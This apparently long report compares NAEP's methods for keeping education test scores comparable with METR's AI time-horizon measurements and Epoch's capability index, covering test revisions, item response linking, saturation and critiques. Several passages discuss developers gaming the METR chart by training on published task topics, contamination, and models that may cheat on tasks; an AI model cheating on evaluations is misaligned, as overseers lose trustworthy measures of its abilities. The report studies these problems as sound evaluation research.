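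ETS published its full analysis of the apparent fall in 1986 reading scores in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the analysis found that reading ability had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and was back at its 1984 level in 1988. The rest of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. The analysis found no single main cause, and several small changes may have added up.

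Its best-known conclusion was "When measuring change, do not change the measure". It also recommended using a new question to measure long-term trends only after two consecutive rounds. NAEP still didn't trust the 1986 results enough to include them in the trend. In the series it published instead, 17-year-olds improved between 1984 and 1988 (Education Week, 1990). If NAEP had included the 1986 results, the public would have seen reading scores fall sharply and then recover sharply.

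The overlap came two years late and worked only because NAEP could still give the old test. ETS's next contract required it to try any design change in an experiment first. Lapointe acknowledged that this would slow changes but thought the delay was reasonable.

### A fixed test beside a changing one

NAEP used two tests rather than follow the maxim strictly, which would have meant testing children on the same material forever. ETS had already been testing some pupils under the old procedures to preserve the link with earlier results. Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that after the anomaly this became a separate programme, the long-term trend test, with nearly the same questions and procedures each time. The main test could then change with the curriculum.

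| | Long-term trend test | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Ages 9, 13 and 17 | Grades 4, 8 and 12 |
| Questions | Mostly multiple choice | Many more written answers |
| Reading trend starts | 1970–71 | 1992 |
| Mathematics trend starts | 1972–73 | 1990 |
| Results for individual states | No | Yes, in some subjects and grades |

Campbell (1996) warns in *NAEP 1994 Trends in Academic Progress* against comparing the two tests' results directly, because they use different questions. The two tests can also show different gaps between groups. Kolen compared boys' and girls' science scores in 1996, using half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles as the unit. The median 13-year-old boy was 0.34 units ahead of the median girl on the trend test. The gap on the main test was 0.13 units among eighth graders, who are about the same age. Kolen suggests that the trend test's heavier use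 of multiple choice may be part of the reason.

A fixed test also becomes outdated. The first mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule, and the reading objectives mentioned library card catalogues. NAEP's board ended the science trend after 1999 because the content was badly out of date and it wasn't clear how to write comparable replacements. The reading and mathematics trends continued, but NAEP had to update the procedures for both in 2004, partly to accommodate pupils with disabilities. It ran the old and new versions side by side that year and published both sets of results, which differed by only a few points.

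Running two tests costs more than running one, and the board has repeatedly considered merging them. Kolen thought two alternatives were promising. NAEP could keep the trend test but replace a few questions at a time, or it could measure trends with the main test and overlap the old and new versions at every revision. The second would need a large research programme and strict limits on changes to the main test. NAEP moved towards the first in 2004, when it began trying out new questions without counting them in the scores, so that it could use them later and release old ones.

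### How common questions link two tests

Replacing questions without breaking the series depends on item response theory. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a pupil answers a question correctly is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the pupil's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the question separates weaker pupils from stronger ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. For a question with *a* = 1, it is 73% for a pupil one unit above that level and 27% for a pupil one unit below. With *a* = 2, these become 88% and 12%.

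A computer estimates *a* and *b* for every question by finding the values that best fit thousands of pupils' answers. The model accounts for which questions each pupil answered, so six right answers on a hard booklet can indicate more ability than eight on an easy one. NAEP estimates how ability is distributed in groups of pupils and doesn't calculate individual scores.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves *θ* − *b* unchanged, so all the probabilities stay the same. Analysts often set a group's average ability to 0. If they analyse two years separately, both groups will have an average of 0, even if the second group is much better.

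Common questions, which appear on both tests, solve this problem. In the simplest case:

| Common question | Difficulty on year 1's scale | Difficulty on year 2's scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The questions are identical, so they look easier in year 2 because the second group is better. Adding 0.5 converts any value from year 2's scale to year 1's. The second group's average becomes 0.5, which is the improvement since year 1. A new question with a difficulty of 1.2 on year 2's scale is 1.7 on year 1's, and can serve as a common question in year 3. NAEP can therefore eventually replace every question and keep the same scale. If the spread of ability also differs between the groups, the conversion needs a multiplier as well as a constant, like Costa's line for AI benchmarks.

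Real links use many more questions, and Kolen says these questions should represent the content of the whole test. ETS couldn't extend its model back to the first mathematics test, in 1972–73. Instead, it took the questions that test shared with the 1977–78 test, fitted a line to the transformed percentages of correct answers, and extrapolated from it. The oldest part of the mathematics trend therefore has a weaker link than the rest. Researchers have started to apply item response theory to AI safety tests too.

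### When a question's difficulty shifts

Linking works only if the common questions are equally hard in both years for pupils of the same ability. Kolen describes a question about acid rain that NAEP asked in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. It got easier, presumably because of news coverage and not because pupils had learned more science.

Suppose question 4 in the table is about acid rain, and its difficulty in year 2 comes out at −0.5 instead of 0.5. Its difference is now 1.5, and the average of the four differences rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which makes the improvement look 50% larger. An analyst can see that question 4 changed much more than the others and drop it, which brings the average back to 0.5. NAEP checks for such questions in every round of the trend test and excludes those whose estimated values have changed a lot.

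This check can only find questions that behave differently from the rest. If all four questions leaked, they might all look easier by the same amount, and the leak would show up in the linked scores as an improvement in ability. The check would also miss a change in procedure that made every question slightly harder. The model assumes that a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends only on the pupil's ability and the question, not on where the question comes in the booklet or how rushed the pupil is. NAEP's *Context Effects* acknowledges that this is never exactly true. It cites the 1986 anomaly as evidence that changes in context and time pressure can cause unacceptably large errors in measuring small changes.

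Kolen also discusses a more fundamental objection by the statistician Harvey Goldstein. Over a long enough period, some questions will get easier and others harder as society changes, so it becomes difficult to say whether the pupils or the questions have changed. This is a serious problem for comparisons between 1971 and 2025, but much less so for rounds a few years apart. In 1983 Goldstein proposed concentrating on relative comparisons, such as whether the gap between boys and girls is narrowing. Relative comparisons can have problems too, since the gap in science depended on which test NAEP used.

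### The move from paper to screens

The main reading and mathematics tests moved from paper in 2015 to a digital version in 2017. The Johns Hopkins Institute for Education Policy warned in *The 2017 NAEP Results* (2018) that the change complicated the usual comparisons between states and with earlier years. Bennett explains in *Interpreting Test-Score Comparisons* (2020) that the effect may be minor if students answer the same multiple-choice questions on screen as on paper. But new question types, or typing an essay instead of writing it by hand, can change how hard a test is and perhaps which skills it measures.

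In 2017 NAEP gave the paper test to one random group of pupils and the digital test to another. It couldn't link the two versions through shared questions alone, because a question might be harder on a screen than on paper. Random groups should have nearly the same spread of ability, so analysts could adjust the digital scale until the two groups' results matched. The paper results connected both groups to earlier years. NAEP had used the same idea in 1988, but in 2017 it ran the overlap during the change instead of two years later.

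A bridge study like this measures the average effect of the change, but the effect may differ from person to person. Bennett gives the example of two pupils taking an online writing test, one who normally writes on a computer and one who normally writes on paper. If a larger share of one state's pupils normally write on paper, a national adjustment will leave that state's scores too low.

State officials have used changes of equipment to challenge disappointing results. Florida's reading scores fell sharply in 2024, when the test moved to school districts' own devices. The 74's *A year ago, experts worried about NAEP's future* (2026) reports that Manny Diaz Jr., then the state's education commissioner, partly blamed the devices and also said the sample of schools was unrepresentative. Diaz had an obvious reason to blame the test, but it is hard to rule out an effect from the devices unless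 similar pupils in the same state take the test on both the old and new ones. The long-term trend test avoids this problem because pupils still take it with pencil and paper.

### Secret questions and low stakes

NAEP releases some questions after a round so that the public can see what pupils are tested on, and it replaces them in small batches. The 1998 reading test had 23 blocks, each with a passage and questions about it. Twenty came from the 1992 and 1994 tests and three were new, which allowed NAEP to publish three blocks and still have enough old ones to measure the trend. A pupil who remembers some questions can't reveal much of the test, because each booklet contains only a few blocks. Some AI benchmarks also keep their prompts secret, but running a model on its developer's servers sends those prompts to the developer.

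Secrecy might not be enough if teachers badly wanted to know the questions, but they have little reason to, since NAEP reports no results for individual pupils or schools. Kolen cites warnings by the researchers Rebecca Zwick and Lyle Jones that this protection would disappear if officials began using the test to judge schools. Teachers would then prepare pupils specifically for NAEP, and scores could rise faster than general ability.

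However, low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because states care about their results. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessment in Elementary and Secondary Education* notes that states must take part in NAEP to receive Title I funding, the main federal money for schools with many poor pupils. The funding doesn't depend on their scores, but politicians use the scores to show that their policies work. Mark White, a Tennessee state legislator who chairs NAEP's board, told The 74 that a comparison with NAEP in 2011 made the state realise that its own school standards were inadequate.

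Low stakes probably explain why teachers and pupils don't try to game NAEP. State officials who want better results can't easily cheat, because they don't have the secret questions and each pupil answers only a few of them, but they can affect who takes the test. In the early years of state results, states that excluded more pupils with disabilities or limited English tended to report larger gains. These exclusions raised averages, perhaps unintentionally, since rules on excluding pupils differed between states.

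Low stakes may also reduce effort. Dale Chu, an education consultant, told The 74 that low motivation has long been a problem in 12th grade, the last year of school. Lesley Muldoon, the board's executive director, disagreed, saying the difficulty was getting enough students of that age into the sample. The trend is still accurate if students have always made the same low effort, but if their effort changes, scores will change even though their skills haven't. Jones worried that finding a way to motivate students could make it impossible to measure the trend.

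### An independent board with a shrinking budget

In 1988 Congress authorised the National Assessment Governing Board to set NAEP's policies, content and schedule. The National Center for Education Statistics, part of the Education Department, runs the tests. This makes it harder for an education secretary to rewrite an embarrassing test, but the board still depends on the department for staff and on Congress for money. APM Reports (2025) puts NAEP's cost at about $190 million a year.

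Well before the latest cuts, the board postponed the 2016 round of the long-term trend test, first to 2020 and then to 2024, mainly to save money for other priorities. According to The Hill's *With student scores flailing, DOGE changes to national tests raise red flags*, 17-year-olds last took the test in 2012.

In March 2025 Education Department layoffs left NCES with only a handful of employees, according to K-12 Dive (2026). On 21 April the National Assessment Governing Board cancelled more than a dozen tests planned up to 2032, including the 2029 round of the long-term trend test. The board (2025) said it had changed only tests that the law does not require, and attributed the decision to the department's need to find efficiencies. It kept the reading and mathematics tests that Congress requires.

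A year later the board voted 16 to 3 to expand the programme. States will be able to get their own results in eighth-grade civics and in 12th-grade reading and mathematics from 2028, and in eighth-grade science from 2029. Muldoon said the expansion would need no extra money if Congress kept funding at $193 million, unless every state wanted to take part. The Trump administration requested $137 million for 2027.

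The board didn't restore the 2029 trend test. Carrillo reports that the next round will be in 2033, eight years after the last. The expansion gives states figures they can use, whereas the trend test produces only national figures, so no state loses results when the board cancels it. This probably helps explain why NAEP's longest and most carefully preserved series has been easier to cut than its newer tests. NAEP can store the booklets until 2033, but it can't go back and test the 9-year-olds of 2029.

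The layoffs may also affect the remaining tests, but not immediately. The 2026 tests were on track in August 2025, according to that month's minutes of the National Assessment Governing Board (2025). Marty West, the board's vice chair, told KQED (2025) that preparations for them had begun as much as five years earlier. If losing experienced staff causes mistakes in writing or linking questions, those mistakes are therefore more likely to appear in the tests of the late 2020s and early 2030s.

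## The length of tasks AI can complete: METR's time horizon

NAEP scores have no natural unit, so a reading score of 290 is only meaningful in comparison with other scores. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, bases its scale on how long people need for the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

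METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is now some of the best-known evidence on how fast AI is improving. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) mention in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared the chart to the Keeling Curve. But METR has changed its tasks twice in the 20 months since the first chart came out, and those changes may account for some of the chart's shape.

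### From human time to a time horizon

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The professionals know nothing about the project beyond the instructions, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need much less.

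Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for the probability *P* that the model succeeds:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon and *β* = 1 has an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks.

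The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *β* = 1. Real curves can be much shallower. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

This is nearly the item response model that NAEP uses, with ln *h* as the AI model's ability and ln *t* as the task's difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long people take to do the task, while NAEP estimates it from pupils' answers. In principle, METR could therefore replace every task and still report results in the same unit, without common questions to link the old and new tests. This works only if new two-hour tasks are about as hard for AI models as the old ones were.

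A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

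### The change from version 1 to version 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its original test suite, Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. It also revised the description or the human time of 53 tasks, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat, so 102 tasks carried over unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

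METR also switched the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute.

METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models that had results on version 1. Some of the rest were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold to use the tools, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR had run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them, but on the old software.

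These are the results for the seven models with published horizons on both versions in METR's comparison:

| Model | Version 1 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
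| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the estimated horizons of the weakest models and raised the rest. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on version 1 and 61 times on version 1.1, although neither model had changed. So no single factor converts version 1 horizons to version 1.1 horizons. Costa found this problem when fitting a line to the same change of tasks.

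As a result, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raises the horizon's estimated growth from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. METR used fewer models for the second estimate, but the two sets mostly overlap.

METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but explains that this isn't very reassuring. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions share most of their tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. It accepted this "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in return for a better set of tasks.

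Some readers took the revision as evidence that AI was progressing faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called the faster estimates of progress the most relevant part of the update. The old version had also shown progress speeding up, with a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024. But the further drop to 89 days on version 1.1 came mainly from the change in how the time horizon was measured.

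### Separating the tasks from the software

NAEP never worked out how much each change to its 1986 reading test had contributed to the anomaly. METR could separate its two changes because it ran three models on both sets of tasks with both programs. These are their time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
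|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks clearly account for the increase in o3's horizon. The new software lowered o3's horizon on the old tasks and barely changed it on the new ones. METR concluded that the software caused a relatively small share of the changes overall.

The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o. On the old tasks, changing only the software cut its horizon by about a third, as much as changing only the tasks did. The confidence intervals are wide, but METR also compared success rates task by task, a more sensitive test, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old software. METR suspects these two models responded better to the old scaffold and prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed across the four combinations, so a check using only that model would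 have missed both effects.

### What the joined trend can show

METR's chart goes back to 2019, but version 1.1 has no results for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. METR therefore combined those models' version 1 results with the version 1.1 results for later models, without any conversion. On the combined trend, the time horizon doubles every 196 days, the same as on version 1 alone.

If re-measuring the early models with version 1.1 halved their horizons, roughly as it did for the two GPT-4 models, the long-run doubling time would fall only from 196 days to about 180. Early 2019 to late 2025 is about 2,500 days, or nearly 13 doublings at 196 days each, and halving the starting point adds one more. As with the early CO2 record, the long-run growth is so large that even a poor link between the old and new measurements barely affects it.

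The join is much less useful for deciding when progress sped up. If the early horizons are too high for the new scale, the chart will understate growth around the join and then show an apparent acceleration. METR noticed that the joined trend fits a straight line slightly worse than the old one. Either a real acceleration or the missing conversion could cause this. To check whether progress sped up, it is therefore better to compare only models that METR measured on the same version.

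### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The fit had penalized large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR reports that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours.

The mistake affected strong models most because the test has too few tasks that are hard for them. A model like Opus 4.6 passes most of the tasks, and none takes people more than 30 hours, so few results show where its success rate drops below 50%. The estimate of that point depends largely on the slope of the curve, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task.

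METR had kept the results of every attempt, so it could recalculate all the horizons without running any model again, as NOAA did with its old pressure and temperature files. But the version number remained 1.1. Someone who compared a figure copied in February with one from April would have mixed two methods without knowing it, unless they had read the update log on METR's website.

### Running out of long tasks

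The correction also led METR to test how much its results depend on other choices. For Opus 4.6, the answer was quite a lot:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

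In the second result, the model's 50% horizon fell even though it did better in the altered data. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the standard curve assigns almost no probability to such failures for such a strong model. Fitting them makes the curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without these failures, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

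The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by professionals fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times in such noisy data are likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. METR's adjustment for this is very uncertain.

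All the results in the table lie within the published confidence interval, mainly because the interval was so wide. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that it had become really hard to distinguish between levels of capability in this range. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated within about a month of its release. In April, the journalist Timothy Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete.

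On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was the last point added to the chart under version 1.1. That version had lasted a little over three months.

### The November 2026 update

METR resumed the series on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on a new set of tasks. Some of these tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. According to figures from The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the most capable models, including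 GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024. The difference is not good evidence that progress has slowed, because in January a change of instrument alone moved the equivalent figure by 20 days, with mostly the same models. The new figure does suggest that rapid growth has continued well beyond the 16 hours that the old tasks could measure reliably.

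The update also includes tasks that a program can't easily score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests. These tests can show whether gains in coding carry over to work that requires judgement. However, a researcher's opinion of a design may change over the years, so these results are harder to compare than scores from a fixed program.

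METR no longer relies on the time horizon alone, even for tasks with clear answers. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on such tasks, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the model's performance on one task, making a small language model train faster.

### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, however long the task is. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced ln *t* in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. They also used item response theory to estimate how hard each task actually was for the models.

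The relation between task length and difficulty for AI was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

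Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's type of curve did, by all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods nearly agreed for the strongest models.

Both GPT-4 models had horizons between 3 and 9 minutes, in the flat region, where a small difference in success rates can change the horizon a lot. The 57% drop in one model's horizon in the January 2026 revision may therefore reflect only a small change in how well it did. METR's doubling time since 2023 starts from these models, so it depends partly on the least meaningful part of the scale.

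Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they rescaled their model's ability estimates without converting them back into human time, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's numbers may therefore be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even where the unit of minutes is misleading. But a straight line may not keep fitting for tasks of 50 or 100 hours, and a flat region there would make a small improvement look huge.

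Another re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), focused on errors in the human times. It accounted for tasks with few successful attempts, tasks that nobody completed, and people who tried and failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

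The trend is more reliable than the horizons because it doesn't change if an error multiplies every human time by the same factor. If one model has a horizon of 1 hour and a later one has 4 hours, multiplying both by 2.3 gives 2.3 and 9.2 hours, which are still two doublings apart.

An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler gives an example: if METR assigned its best professionals to the hardest tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate both the horizons of recent models and the speed of progress. Testing for this requires data on who did which task, which ErnestScribbler asked METR for.

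### Can developers game the measurement?

In December 2025 the LessWrong user shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that the series was too easy to influence. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Most of these tasks come from a collection called HCAST, and a published paper describes the topic of each HCAST task. A developer could buy or generate training material on the same topics, many of which involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning. It might also do this without METR in mind, since AI companies want to sell these skills.

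The essay also objected that the rising trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. A METR employee replied that other curves also give an exponential trend, and posted an example. The employee attributed the trend to METR's task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. Other readers got similar results with different methods, and the essay's author eventually accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

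The objection about the number of tasks held up better. A co-author of the original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people overrate the time horizon. A commenter defended the exponential trend by citing six years of data and similar trends on other sets of tasks. Another replied that six years of data are weak evidence about the most recent change in speed, which many people use the chart to judge.

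METR later checked whether models do better on the 34 of its 228 tasks that it has made public. Leaving these out usually changed a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, in either direction. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, mainly because it had done very well on a few public tasks in machine learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research ones. METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the horizon estimate.

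This check addresses contamination but not the essay's main concern. A developer that trains heavily on cybersecurity contests will improve on METR's private contests too. The improvement is real, but it makes the time horizon a poorer guide to what models can do elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up similarly on work that is harder to verify.

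### Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Instead of depending on a single set of tasks, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Like NAEP's scores, it uses item response theory, and the formula has the same basic form, but whole benchmarks take the place of individual questions. If the slope is 1, a model should score 73% on a benchmark whose difficulty is one unit below the model's ability, and 88% if the difficulty is two units below.

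Models that have taken more than one benchmark provide the link. In this invented example, every slope is 1:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | | 73% |

If we set X's ability to 0, the old benchmark's difficulty is also 0, because X scores 50% on it. Y scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts its ability at 2. Y scores 27% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above Y's ability, at 3. Z's ability is one unit above the new benchmark's difficulty, at 4. X and Z are now on the same scale even though they have never taken the same test.

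With this method, the series can continue after a benchmark saturates, as long as some models are tested on both that benchmark and its successor. These models link the two benchmarks, as common questions link NAEP's tests. A model with fixed weights makes a good link because its abilities don't change between tests.

The link depends on those models' scores being accurate. If Y's training data had included some of the new benchmark's answers, Y might have scored 50% on it. The benchmark's difficulty would then seem to be 2, and Z's estimated ability would drop from 4 to 3. With dozens of models on each benchmark, one inflated score has little effect, but contamination that affects most recent models would not average out.

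The index also has no unit that means anything outside AI testing. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, since nobody has timed people on all of them. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. We need such a scale to say that AI is accelerating. The flat region in METR's data is an example of the problem, because even a scale in minutes exaggerates small differences there. Either series can still show which of two models is better.

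A composite index needs versions too. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI changed its statistical method in 2026 to get better estimates of uncertainty. The index also can't replace tests of a particular danger, because a model could become much better at breaking into computers while its average over many benchmarks barely changed.

Some analysts convert index scores into time horizons for models that METR hasn't measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, but much of it probably arises because METR's tasks are tidier and more self-contained than ordinary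 work. METR has long warned that models do worse on messier tasks.

### Paying for human baselines

METR's human baseline times become more expensive to collect as AI improves. Professionals typically make about four attempts at each task, so timing a one-hour task takes around four hours of paid work. Timing a task that takes a working week would require about 160 hours, and some of the attempts would fail. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the tasks needed to measure it become about ten times as long each year.

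By January 2026, METR had fallen behind on timing people on its longest tasks. People had completed 6 of the 14 longest tasks in version 1 under timed conditions, but only 5 of the 31 longest in version 1.1. Researchers estimated how long the rest would take. Timing people on the other 26 would have taken more than 800 hours of skilled work, even if each needed only eight hours. METR therefore extended the scale, in the range where the best models were, mostly with estimates, which are less accurate than timed results.

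Testing a model also takes at least one to two weeks. METR first tries the model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold, then runs it six times on every task in the main set. Staff review runs in which the model may have cheated and rescore them if necessary. METR doesn't promise to measure every important release, and in 2026 its website listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

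METR is a non-profit that asks for donations, and Anthropic did not pay it to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.2. The lack of payment removes one reason to please the developer, but METR still needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the evaluation, although METR approved the final text. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

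### How METR keeps its tasks secret

METR keeps the instructions and solutions of about 85% of the version 1.1 tasks private. It asks people not to train on the public ones, but it can't enforce this. When it tests an open model on another company's servers, it uses only providers that agree not to retain data.

The information that lets outsiders check METR's time horizon would also help a developer that wanted to train for the test. Nguyen and Fithian could re-analyse the time horizon because METR publishes its analysis code, the human time for each task and the result of every run. The published topics and task lengths also let shash42 count the 14 tasks on which the 2025 trend depended. METR could hide the topics of future tasks and still publish the results, but then outsiders would find it harder to judge whether a new set of tasks measures the same thing as the old one.

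## Re-running older models on one version of a test

An AI model's weights are a file, so if someone keeps the file and can still run it, researchers can give a model from 2023 a test written in 2026. Nobody can go back and sample the air of 1958 or test the nine-year-olds of 1971 again. The plankton survey's archive comes closest to a stored model, but analysts can only recount what is already on the silk, while a model can answer new questions.

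Researchers can therefore often put every model generation through the same version of a test, with no scores to convert.

### When an old model can still run

Re-running works best with open models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. *The Moving Target*, which tested twelve of them, identifies each by the exact revision of its files. Researchers also need software to run the models, and its settings can affect the answers. The study compressed all twelve models to fit on modest hardware and had to use a different number format for the Gemma models because the usual one was unstable for two of them.

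Closed models run only on servers that the developer or its partners control. Once the developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't test it again, which is how METR lost access to some of the models on its chart. Some developers have promised to keep the weights of retired models, but an outside evaluator would still need the developer's permission to run them. Evaluators who revise a test should therefore run the older closed models on it immediately, because those models may be unavailable by the time they need a comparison.

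### A number for comparability and a letter for the rest

Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's open library of more than 200 tests, gives each test a version, such as 3-A, that shows which results are comparable. Under the rules in *Task Versioning*, the maintainers raise the number when a change could give the same model a different score, such as new questions, a reworded prompt or a correction to the scoring. They move to the next letter when a change affects only how people run the test, such as a new name for a setting. Old commands may then stop working, but old scores are still comparable. A single change can require both a new number and a new letter.

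The library adopted this system on 18 February 2026. Its earlier versions had labels like 2.0.1, which didn't by themselves show whether two scores were comparable.

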